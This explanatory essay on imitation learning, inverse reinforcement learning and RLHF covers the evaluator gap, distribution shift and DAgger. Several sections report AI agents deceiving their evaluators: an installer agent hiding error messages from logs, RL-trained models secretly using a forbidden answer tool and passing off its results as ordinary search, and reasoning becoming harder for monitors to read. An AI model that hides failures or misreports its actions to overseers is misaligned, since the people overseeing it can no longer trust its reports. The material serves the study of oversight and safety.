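# The special difficulties of imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning

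## Three ways to train a system from human judgement or behaviour

Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) train an AI system from examples of behaviour. In imitation learning, the system (the learner) trains to do what a demonstrator does. In IRL, a program works out from the demonstrator's behaviour which goals the demonstrator seems to pursue, and the learner then trains towards those goals. In a third method, direct supervision, an evaluator, which may be a person or another program, scores what the learner itself does. Engineers use all three, often on the same system, and each can produce a system that does something other than what its makers wanted.

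### States, actions and rewards

The three methods share a vocabulary, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) sets out for robots and virtual characters and which applies equally well to a person driving a car. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed, the traffic around it and the colour of the light ahead. An *action* is what the driver does next, such as braking or turning the wheel two degrees. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It is written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, so a cautious driver's policy might assign 0.95 to braking at an amber light. Drivers see only part of the state, so a real policy has to work from that part. A *trajectory* is the whole record of the drive as a sequence of alternating states and actions.

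Each step also has a *reward*, a number that measures how desirable the step was, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + ….

Suppose a driver loses 1 point for every minute on the road, gains 30 for getting home and loses 1,000 for a crash, with no discounting. A twenty-minute drive has a return of 10. A faster style gets the driver home in sixteen minutes, for a return of 14. But if one such drive in a hundred ends in a crash, the expected return drops to about 4. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise the expected return, so with these numbers it should favour the slower style. If the designer had set the crash penalty at 100, the faster style would win, at roughly 13 against 10, though hardly any designer who chose 100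 would have intended that result.

### Christiano's setting

In the 2016 essay "The reward engineering problem", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks where such numbers should come from when the task has no simple goal and we just want the system to behave well. He calls the system in training A. In each episode, A acts in some environment and produces a transcript, which is a trajectory in the terms above. Some procedure turns the transcript into a reward between 0 and 1, and A trains to get as much reward as it can. The difficulty is choosing a procedure that makes good decisions A's best strategy for earning reward.

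Christiano then assumes a helper, H, which could be a person or a machine. H is smarter than A and makes good decisions, and the procedure can consult H any number of times, regardless of the resources required. This generous assumption is useful because it rules out failures caused by H's incompetence or bad intentions, so any remaining failure must lie in conveying H's judgement to A.

He knows of three basic ways to use H.

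| Route | What H supplies | What A's training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision | Scores for A's transcripts, or choices between two of them | H's evaluation |
| Imitation learning | Transcripts of H's own behaviour | Likeness to H's behaviour |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Transcripts of H's own behaviour | A reward function that H appears to be maximising, at least roughly |

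Imitation learning uses H's behaviour to learn a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same data to infer a reward function. Under direct supervision, H judges A's behaviour rather than demonstrating its own, and must do so without access to what happened inside A when it chose its actions (the evaluator gap).

### Copying: the behaviour cloning loss

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. It treats the recorded states as questions and the demonstrator's actions as the right answers, and trains the policy to predict one from the other. For each recorded pair the loss, which training tries to make small, is

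loss(s, a) = −ln π(a | s)

where a is the action the demonstrator took in state s. Say the demonstrator braked at an amber light. A policy that gives braking a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11, one that gives it 0.5 incurs 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 incurs 4.6.

Santana derives the formula from the probability that the learner's policy would produce the recorded actions. Santana treats the state-action pairs as independent, so this probability is the product of π(a | s) over all of them. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. For a continuous action, such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions.

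This loss does not depend on the consequences of an action. Giving a probability of 0.01 to a demonstrated emergency stop adds a loss of 4.6, and so does giving 0.01 to a demonstrated, harmless lane change. The loss also does not distinguish good habits from bad ones. If seven in ten drivers brake at a certain amber light, the policy with the lowest loss brakes there seven times in ten, whether or not braking was wise. And because the average covers only states that the demonstrator visited, the loss does not measure how the policy acts in situations that only the learner gets into, which is the problem of distribution shift.

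*Supervised fine-tuning*, the training of a language model on example responses, has the same objective as cloning. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares this objective with that of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raises the sum of log π(y | x) over prompts x and responses y in a fixed dataset, while reinforcement learning raises the average reward R(x, y) over responses that the model itself generates. Cloning therefore never uses the learner's own output. The kind of imitation that Christiano thought most plausible in 2016 does use it. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell A's transcripts from H's, and A earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its transcripts for H's.

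### Inferring: the noisily rational human

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how most algorithms do this. The reward is commonly a weighted sum of features, which for a driving route might include speed limits and the number of stop signs. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the reward better explains the routes a driver took, then trains a policy on that reward. It repeats these steps until neither the weights nor the policy changes much.

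"Explains" needs a model of how goals lead to behaviour. Assuming perfectly rational people would be too strict, since a single wrong turn could then rule out every sensible goal. The usual choice is a person who is rational with some noise, or *Boltzmann-rational*. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a general form:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

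Here c is the option the person picks, r(c) is its value, and the sum runs over every option c′ that was open to them. The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its value. The constant β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0, as *Human irrationality* (2021) points out, choices are uniformly random, and as β grows without limit they approach perfection. If the motorway is worth 2 to a commuter and the back road 1, the commuter takes the motorway 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. When the choice is a single action rather than a whole route, the action's *Q-value* replaces r(c). This is the expected return from taking that action and acting well afterwards.

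Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula by assuming that a person settles for options that are on average close to the best, and assuming as little as possible beyond that. The formula is a convenient idealisation, and real people also err in systematic ways that no value of β describes.

An observer can now use the model and Bayes' rule to infer the commuter's preferences from their trips. Suppose the commuter cares either about time (motorway 2, back road 1) or about scenery (motorway 1, back road 2), and the observer initially considers the two equally likely. At β = 1, each trip by motorway multiplies the odds in favour of time by e, about 2.7, so after three trips the observer is 95% sure that the commuter cares about time. At β = 5, a single trip is enough for 99%. At β = 0, no number of trips would change the odds. The conclusion therefore depends on β, which somebody has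 to supply, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard approaches treat it as a fixed parameter.

What the observer infers also depends on the options the person had. Jeon and colleagues show that one formula covers both comparisons and demonstrations. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories being compared, but in a demonstration they are all the trajectories the person could have produced. Nobody lists those, so the observer has to guess them. For example, if a driver took the back road because roadworks had closed the motorway, an observer who didn't know about the closure would wrongly infer that the driver likes the scenery.

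This overlap makes the boundary between the routes less clear. The best-known form of direct supervision for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their picks, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. The reward model's probability for a pick is given by the formula above, with two options and β = 1. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) therefore count RLHF as a kind of IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. That is fair as a description of the mathematics, but for sorting failures it is more useful to ask whose behaviour people are looking at. RLHF counts as direct supervision because people typically look at the learner's behaviour, whereas in IRL they look at the demonstrator's.

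### Why copy or infer at all

The main reason to learn from demonstrations is that many tasks are easier to show than to score, as the crash penalty above illustrates. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how the different things a driver wants should trade off. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* argues from practice that engineers carefully weigh the terms of a path planner's cost function against each other, when a few good demonstrations would often be much less work.

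Demonstrations can help even when scoring is trivial. Anyone can tell who won a game of Go, but a program that plays at random almost never wins, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Sun and van der Schaar mention AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as one of the systems that overcame this by starting from human play. They also say that asking chatbot users to write ideal answers is expensive and tiring, while asking them which of two answers is better is cheap. Parking a car is therefore easier to show than to score, but writing an essay often isn't, so the comparison needs checking for each task.

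IRL is also attractive because an inferred goal might carry over to new situations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has no guidance at a junction the expert never passed. A robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. The goal may also still apply to a machine with different limbs or a different engine, for which the expert's exact movements would be wrong.

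That example is a thought experiment, but *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a real four-legged robot whose learned reward for foot placement generalised to different terrains. The survey does not recommend IRL for every problem. It advises asking whether the reward or the policy describes the behaviour more compactly, and says the answer depends entirely on the problem. Expecting a reward to transfer also assumes that the algorithm found the right one, but the same behaviour is usually optimal for many different rewards (reward ambiguity).

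### Where the routes are in use

In a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning are therefore both behaviour cloning, as Sun and van der Schaar observe. Reinforcement learning usually follows. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the makers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned it on a small curated set of worked reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on the best outputs of the resulting model, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The demonstrator in the second round of fine-tuning was thus a product of the same training run. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports a simpler process for an open model for mathematics and search, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes an RLHF stage for open-ended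 quality, where no program can check the answer. An openly available reward model, itself a language model, generates all the rewards in that stage.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes how robots learn from demonstrations recorded on many different robots, from simulation and from feedback on real attempts. Google DeepMind says its *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* can adapt to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples.

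Most driving systems that go straight from camera images to motion imitate logs of human driving, according to *DriveZero* (2026). Its own system instead trains one policy, which has privileged information about the scene, by reinforcement in simulated traffic, then trains a second policy, which has only cameras, to imitate the first one's drives. The robotaxi company Waymo also combines training methods. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers fine-tune on the company's driving data, along with feedback signals for reinforcement learning and for an evaluating component called the Critic. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* summarize the imitation stage as remembering "what the expert did". They add a later stage in which users rank the model's outputs, because predicting the next token and satisfying people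 are different objectives.

Because the three routes are so mixed, a developer who finds a fault has to know where it came from. A fault specific to copying might be fixed by a round of direct supervision, and vice versa, but switching routes won't fix a fault common to all three. The developer therefore needs to know which difficulties are specific to copying and inferring, and which all three routes share.

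## The copied picture: what no evaluator can see

Christiano uses a drawing to illustrate the difficulty that all three routes share. Asked for an original picture, A changes a few things in an existing one and hands in the result. If originality matters, this is bad work, but H may well fail to notice, even though H is smarter than A. A had to look at only one source, while H would have to compare the result with every picture A might have used to rule out copying. At a thousand comparisons a second, checking one drawing against a billion pictures takes more than eleven days, and training involves a great many drawings. Image search finds near-duplicates much faster, but a borrowed composition with new colours and figures is harder to find.

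### What H would need to know

Christiano's condition for direct supervision is that H must be better informed than A about what is good. A's best estimate of H's score is then also its best estimate of the picture's real quality, so A learns to improve the picture by learning to raise the score. The condition fails even though H is smarter by assumption, because A is especially well informed about its own action. The computation that produced the picture is evidence about the picture that H may not have.

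Suppose a skilful original picture is worth 0.8 and a skilful copy 0.1. A doesn't draw very well, so its own original work is worth 0.5, and H scores it correctly. When H sees a skilful picture, it estimates a one in twenty chance that the picture is a copy, so it gives a score of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765. That is a sensible estimate from what H can see, but A scores 0.765 by copying and 0.5 by drawing, so training teaches it to copy. If H instead thought that nine skilful pictures in ten were copies, it would give each one 0.17. A would then get a lower score for copying than for its own work, but it would also get a lower score if it learned to draw well.

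jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, puts the condition more exactly: H's score must be an *efficient* estimate relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't foresee in which direction the score will be wrong. The examples are puzzles whose solutions are easier to produce than to check. In one, A solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands in part of its answer. H should reward the part if it belongs to some complete solution. H can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions disagree with A's part, and that doesn't settle whether A's part can be completed.

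Another puzzle uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to run backwards. The good outputs are those the function produces from inputs beginning with 111. A picks such an input and computes the output. H sees only the output and can't tell it from any other string, however clever H is. If A also handed over the input, H could check the output at once. In the reversed puzzle, the good outputs are those that do *not* come from such an input. An honest A picks a string at random, but has nothing to hand over that would prove the string is good. Originality resembles the reversed puzzle, because an original work is one that has no source.

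Christiano thinks that if H gives low scores to anything it can't check, A will have no incentive to use some of what it has learned. Some actions have good consequences for reasons that are very hard to discover, and A may have learned in training that they work. If A avoids these actions because H scores them low, the system will do worse than one from a less careful developer.

Christiano later gives a higher-stakes example, an agent that protects a computer system. The owner gives a high reward whenever no attack seems to have happened, so an attack the owner can't detect doesn't lower the agent's reward. Access to all the traffic wouldn't solve this, because a person can make almost no sense of a stream of bits crossing an interface and could still miss the attack.

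### The same picture under imitation and IRL

Suppose the developer gives up on scoring and has H draw thousands of original pictures for A to imitate. In adversarial imitation, A is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its pictures for H's. A good copy differs from an original in having a source somewhere. To tell them apart, the discriminator would have to find that source, which H could not do, so A may get as much reward for copying as for drawing something new.

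The discriminator is worse off than H was. A judge can at least ask how A made the picture, but the discriminator can't see A's internal state, because that would reveal who drew the picture, which is what it has to work out. Christiano therefore expected the problem to be even harder for imitation than for direct supervision.

Under IRL, A trains on a reward function that a program inferred from H's pictures. If the function takes in a transcript and returns a number, it is an evaluator like any other, and it scores a copied picture as a human judge would if they saw only the picture. Even if the program correctly inferred that H values originality, the function would still have to distinguish original pictures from copied ones.

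Christiano mentions a possible solution, which is to apply the reward function to possible worlds instead of transcripts. A world in which A copied the picture would then get a low reward however good the picture looked. A would use its own model of the world to predict which world an action leads to, and that model could include the picture's source. But this only works if A plans with an explicit model that the developer can attach the reward function to. In 2016, Christiano thought it was unclear whether the most effective learning methods would allow this. The reinforcement learning now common for language models scores responses rather than possible worlds.

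### Whether behaviour cloning escapes

In behaviour cloning, the learner only predicts H's next stroke. Nobody scores its pictures, so there is no evaluator to fool. A habit of copying makes its predictions worse, because H's next picture will not be a copy.

The behaviour cloning loss gives a rough estimate of how much worse a clone does when it copies. Suppose a clone copies a stored picture with probability q and otherwise draws exactly as H does. Each new picture by H then adds −ln(1 − q) to the loss, compared with a perfect clone. This is 0.69 for a clone that copies half the time and 0.01 for one that copies one time in a hundred. A clone that always copies has an infinite loss. Cloning therefore penalises copying, though only weakly when copying is rare. Of the methods discussed so far, it is the only one that escapes the evaluator gap in this respect.

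Imitation doesn't fully solve this problem. Training goes over the same recorded pictures many times, and a large network can lower its loss by storing them. It may then reproduce H's own drawings, which isn't original either. Developers can check for this by measuring the loss on pictures that they kept out of training. They also have to be sure that H's pictures were original, which means judging the demonstrator's originality instead of the learner's. Selecting among the learner's outputs also requires an evaluator again. DeepSeek did this when it fine-tuned R1 on the best outputs of an earlier stage. That round uses a cloning loss, but the model still learns to copy if the selection favours skilful copies.

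Christiano accepts that supervised learning, of which cloning is a case, doesn't need informed oversight to give the learner the right objective. He thinks developers would still need it to make sure that the trained system behaves well on unusual inputs. He also doubts that supervised learning alone can compete with reinforcement learning, and most of the language models in the previous section are trained with both. Cloning therefore avoids the gap, but few developers have been willing to rely on it alone.

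### Feedback from people who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the evaluator gap a mathematical form. Their setting is RLHF, where people compare the agent's trajectories. The agent has access to the full state at every step, while the human sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. From the observations o the human forms a belief B(s | o), which assigns a probability to each sequence of states s that might lie behind them. If G(s) is the true return of a sequence, the return it appears to have is

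G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

where o is what the human sees of s, and the sum runs over everything that the human thinks may have happened. The human chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with apparent returns in place of true ones. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the human saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation, then with enough comparisons RLHF learns G_obs, up to a constant, and trains the agent to maximise it.

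Their main example is an agent that installs software. It has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now stop or go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also keep error messages out of the log while installing CUDA. If it does so and the installation fails, it loses 6 points instead of 5, because the human dislikes hidden failures. A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the agent stopped (a total of 1) or that it hid a failure (a total of −5).

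Suppose the installation works half the time, and a human who sees such a log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. The human then values the log at −2. An agent that hides errors gets 11 when the installation succeeds and an apparent −2 when it fails, for an average of 4.5. An agent that logs errors gets 11 or −4, for an average of 3.5. Training therefore favours hiding errors, although the true average for hiding them is only 3.

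| After installing the driver, the agent | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Suspicion helps to some extent. A silent log looks worth 1 − 6p, where p is the human's suspicion, and a logged failure is worth −4, so hiding a failure looks worse than showing it once p exceeds five sixths. But a suspicious human also misjudges an agent that has nothing to hide. In the right half of the table, the installation nearly always fails, so the agent should stop. Because the human takes the silence for a hidden failure, stopping looks worth −4.4, and training favours a visible attempt that will probably fail. In this example, no level of suspicion leads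 ordinary RLHF to the right choice when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping. It produces either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success.

Lang and colleagues define the two failures by how far the apparent return, G_obs, differs from the true return, G. The overestimation error of a sequence is G_obs − G when that is positive, and the underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the human. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and is truly worse, which means the agent gives up too much true return to make a good impression. Their everyday example is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting on the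 details of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They then prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly best, and wouldn't settle on the truly best one, the learned policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof compares a policy's true average return, J, with its apparent one, J_obs. The difference J_obs − J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its difference is larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular variant of RLHF that doesn't use a separate reward model.

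*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality: a worse policy can win only if the evaluation errs in its favour by at least as much as it loses in true return. In the left half of the table, hiding errors earns 0.5 less true return than logging them, and the evaluation overrates it by 1.5.

There may be no level of trust that avoids both failures, as another of Lang and colleagues' examples shows. The agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. The human wants it to do so without filling the log with detail. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation is silent. If the installation has even odds of success, a human who thinks there is less than a 30% chance that silence means success will train the agent to produce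 long logs. Above 30%, the human will train it not to install NumPy at all, because silence already looks good enough.

The copied picture fits the same mathematics if the hidden part of the state includes how A made the picture. G_obs is then the 0.765 that H gave, G is 0.1, and the overestimation error is 0.665. Lang and colleagues also describe an ideal case in which J_obs equals J even if the human observes nothing. The human in this case knows the agent's policy exactly, understands the environment and reasons perfectly, so they can calculate how well the policy does on average without watching. No real evaluator is in this position, but the case suggests that knowing how the agent chooses can make up for not seeing what it did.

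### When the human's view is modelled correctly

A developer might accept that people see only part of what happened and correct for it by giving the learning program the exact belief B. The program can then look for return functions that explain the human's choices given what the human believed. Lang and colleagues show that more than one return function can still fit. If two return functions have the same average under every belief the human might form, they lead to the same choices, so no amount of feedback can separate them. Lang and colleagues call what remains the *ambiguity*.

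The feedback in the CUDA example is ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the human's choices reveal only an average of the values of the two cases. If the human thinks the cases equally likely, the feedback fits a value of 10 for each, but it also fits 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for a success with errors suppressed. An agent trained on the second pair of values will hide errors. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, because the other trajectories determine the missing value.

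Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these examples with a simulated human. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, and the corrected method chose the right one in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors, which the ambiguity allows. One of the three successful versions also had some ambiguity, and they attribute its success to luck. They also prove that without ambiguity, small mistakes in the assumed belief cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. The environments were tiny and the belief matrix was known, so the experiments show that the correction can work but provide little evidence about how it would perform at scale.

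No real person assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes the human's belief as a list of features, each with a strength. One of its examples is an early experiment with a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, the developer can treat their approval as approval of grasping, and training can then encourage actual grasping.

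They show that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs across all observations can be added and scaled to produce every set of features that can really occur. Suppose there are only two features, grasping the ball and hovering in front of it. If every video makes the evaluators believe in a grasp, their feedback determines the value of grasping but not of hovering. Adding a few videos from the side, where they recognise hovering, would determine both. The evaluators can still misread the front view, as long as the developer knows that they do.

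The main difficulty is getting that knowledge, and Lang and Forré concede that nobody even has a full list of the features people use. They propose building the belief model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model whose internal representations may already contain features close to human ones. They prove that the belief model needn't match the human's exactly, provided it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. The proposal is preliminary, and they present no experiments with it. To work for the copied picture, it would need a good account of when H mistakes copies for originals, as well as H's feedback on some pictures that H recognises as copies.

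*RLHS* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which people mispredict the consequences of an interaction, such as what happens once a user acts on the system's advice. It simulates those consequences and then collects feedback in hindsight. Hindsight would help with a copied picture only if someone had since recognised the source.

### Showing the evaluator how the action came about

If the evaluator lacks information that the agent has, the obvious fix is to provide it. Christiano calls this task informed oversight. Li and colleagues tested a simple version, in which a monitor reads the full record of what an agent did. In one task, small open language models answered questions using a search tool, but also had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. Before training, the models used the forbidden tool in under 1% of episodes. After reinforcement learning on the part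 that a rater would see, they used it in more than 99%, and in 5% to 15% of episodes, depending on the model, they presented the result as if it came from ordinary search.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor alongside the agent. The monitor earned reward for pointing out deception, a separate verifier checked its claims against the record, and the agent lost reward for every claim the verifier confirmed. Use of the forbidden tool fell to about zero, and the share of questions the models answered correctly without it rose from between 16% and 33% before any training to between 38% and 47%. A monitor much smaller than the agent did just as well. This fits Christiano's diagnosis, suggesting that what the evaluator can see may matter more than how clever it is. Monitors that didn't train along with the agent were less reliable.

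In these experiments, the record contained the forbidden act because every use of the tool left an entry, but a copied picture may leave none. Christiano distinguishes two ways A might copy a painting. If A used an attention mechanism to look at it, the developer can tell H which painting it was. If A memorised it during training, the source is spread over A's weights, and nobody knows in advance where to look. jessicat makes the related point that H has to understand something about how A is built to use A's thoughts, and that a remedy without this requirement would be better.

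For the harder case, Christiano suggests training A to explain itself. Along with each picture, A would point out the training images that most resemble it, and H would check those few instead of all of them. He gives two reasons why this may be difficult. First, there are a huge number of possible explanations, and defining which are good is complicated. Second, A is trained to get high scores, and a helpful explanation will sometimes lower its score. With the made-up numbers from before, a copied picture scores 0.765 if H isn't shown its source and 0.1 if H is. If the same reward covers the picture and the explanation, A learns to leave the source out of its explanations.

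Li and colleagues' results show a sign of this conflict. In a role-playing task, the agent had a hidden bad motive or had made a mistake that the user didn't know about, and the user then asked about it. Agents trained with the monitor mostly admitted it, but for all three models, the reward model scored them lower than agents trained on the reward alone. For one model, the average score fell from 1.8 to about −0.2. Because the reward model gave higher scores to less honest answers, only the outside penalty gave the agents an incentive to be honest.

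Another approach is to reward the explanation separately. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage for a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The stage rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's output. The reward doesn't depend on any evaluator's verdict, so the model gains nothing by concealing bad news. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and the reasoning improved in all three. This answers part of Christiano's objection, but reasoning can help a reader predict the output and still leave out the one fact that H needs. A plan such as "a lighthouse at dusk, seen from the left" describes much of the coming picture but doesn't reveal where the idea came from.

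Explanations may not protect H from pictures that exploit its biases. Christiano also hoped they would, since H could see how A had chosen the pictures, but that assumes the exploitation takes place in A's reasoning. It may instead come from training, which reinforces whatever scores well. A could acquire a habit that appeals to a weakness in H's judgement without ever representing H or the weakness, and an honest account of A's reasoning would then not reveal it. To recognise the exploitation, H would have to know how the habit arose during training.

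Even so, monitors that read a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than those that see only its actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommend adding this kind of monitoring to other safety methods, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could destroy it. The evaluator itself can make reasoning less readable, since *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a wrongly specified reward as a cause. In late 2026 the reasoning of leading models is still useful to monitors but is becoming less so. The system card for OpenAI's Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decline from earlier models, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought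 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two imperfect proxies that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they grow more intelligent.

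## The drifting driver: errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Behaviour cloning mostly avoids the evaluator gap, but it suffers from distribution shift. Once the learner starts acting, its small errors lead it into situations its training examples don't cover.

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), learned from 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the correct steering direction, rather than from a person's driving. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a person's driving, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of how to return to the middle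 of the road after a mistake.

In Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), a network learned to predict a person's steering from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels while the person drove a van at about 4 miles per hour. After about five minutes, the network could take over and drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. But the person had kept to the middle of the road. If the network steers slightly too far left and the van ends up half a metre off centre, the camera shows a view that was in no training example, so the next steering command is less reliable than the last. That command may take the van further off centre, where the view is even less familiar.

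Pomerleau used software to create the missing views. It shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van seemed to be up to 1.75 metres from its true position, and adjusted the person's steering to allow for each shift. Networks trained in this way drove for up to half a mile on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. The method requires engineers to calculate what the camera would see from another position and what a good driver would do there. They usually can't calculate the equivalent views and actions for a robot that folds shirts.

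### Why the cost can grow with the square of the time

Let T be the number of steps in a drive, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the clone's error rate, meaning the probability that it chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the *demonstrator* visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound and that the bound on the clone's extra cost grows quadratically with T:

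J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a drive. A short argument proves the bound, at least when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state.

1. Imagine that the clone and the demonstrator set out from the same place, with the same traffic and the same luck. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states.
2. Their first difference, at step t, therefore happens in a state that the demonstrator also reached. Its probability is at most εₜ, the clone's error rate in the states that the demonstrator visits at step t.
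3. After that, ε puts no limit on the clone's errors. At worst, step t and every later step cost 1 where they would have cost the demonstrator nothing, which adds T − t + 1.
4. The expected extra cost is then at most the sum of εₜ · (T − t + 1) over all steps. Each bracket is at most T, and the εₜ add up to Tε because ε is their average. The result is T²ε.

Suppose a drive has 100 steps, the error rate is 0.001 per step, and the road has a deep ditch on either side. The first error puts the van in the ditch, and every step from then on costs 1. The chance of this happening during the drive is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and on average it ruins about half the drive, so the expected cost is about 4.9. The bound gives 10 because step 4 treats every error as if it happened at the start. Without the ditch, if each error cost only the step at which it happened, the expected cost would be 0.1.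 The same is true of a program that labels 100 unrelated photographs with the same error rate. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the expected cost to 0.2 without the ditch and to 18.8 with it.

Quadratic growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula from earlier work on predicting sequences. The formula applies to a program that reads a string of digits and, after each digit, uses its own previous answer to report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. One mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, the formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong answers in a string of 100 digits.

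### DAgger: asking the demonstrator about the learner's situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

1. Record some of the demonstrator's drives and train a clone on them.
2. Let the clone drive, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new clone on the whole.
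5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the clone that performs best in validation.

The demonstrator can also take over some of the driving in the early rounds, because the first clones spend a lot of time in states that a better clone would never reach.

The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, in which a program must repeatedly choose a policy while the test keeps changing. In DAgger the test changes because each clone gets into different states. DAgger always chooses the policy that would have done best on all the tests so far, a strategy called follow-the-leader. For suitable loss functions, the strategy's average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one clone in the series must therefore do nearly that well in the states it gets into when it drives alone.

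To turn this into a bound on cost, let ε now be the error rate in the learner's own states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε

The proof compares a drive in which the learner takes the first t steps and the demonstrator takes the rest with one in which the learner takes the first t + 1. Their expected costs differ only if the learner errs at the extra step, and then by at most u. After T such changes, the learner does the whole drive, and the total difference is at most uTε. DAgger achieves this bound to within a constant in a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, with ε now the loss of the best policy in hindsight.

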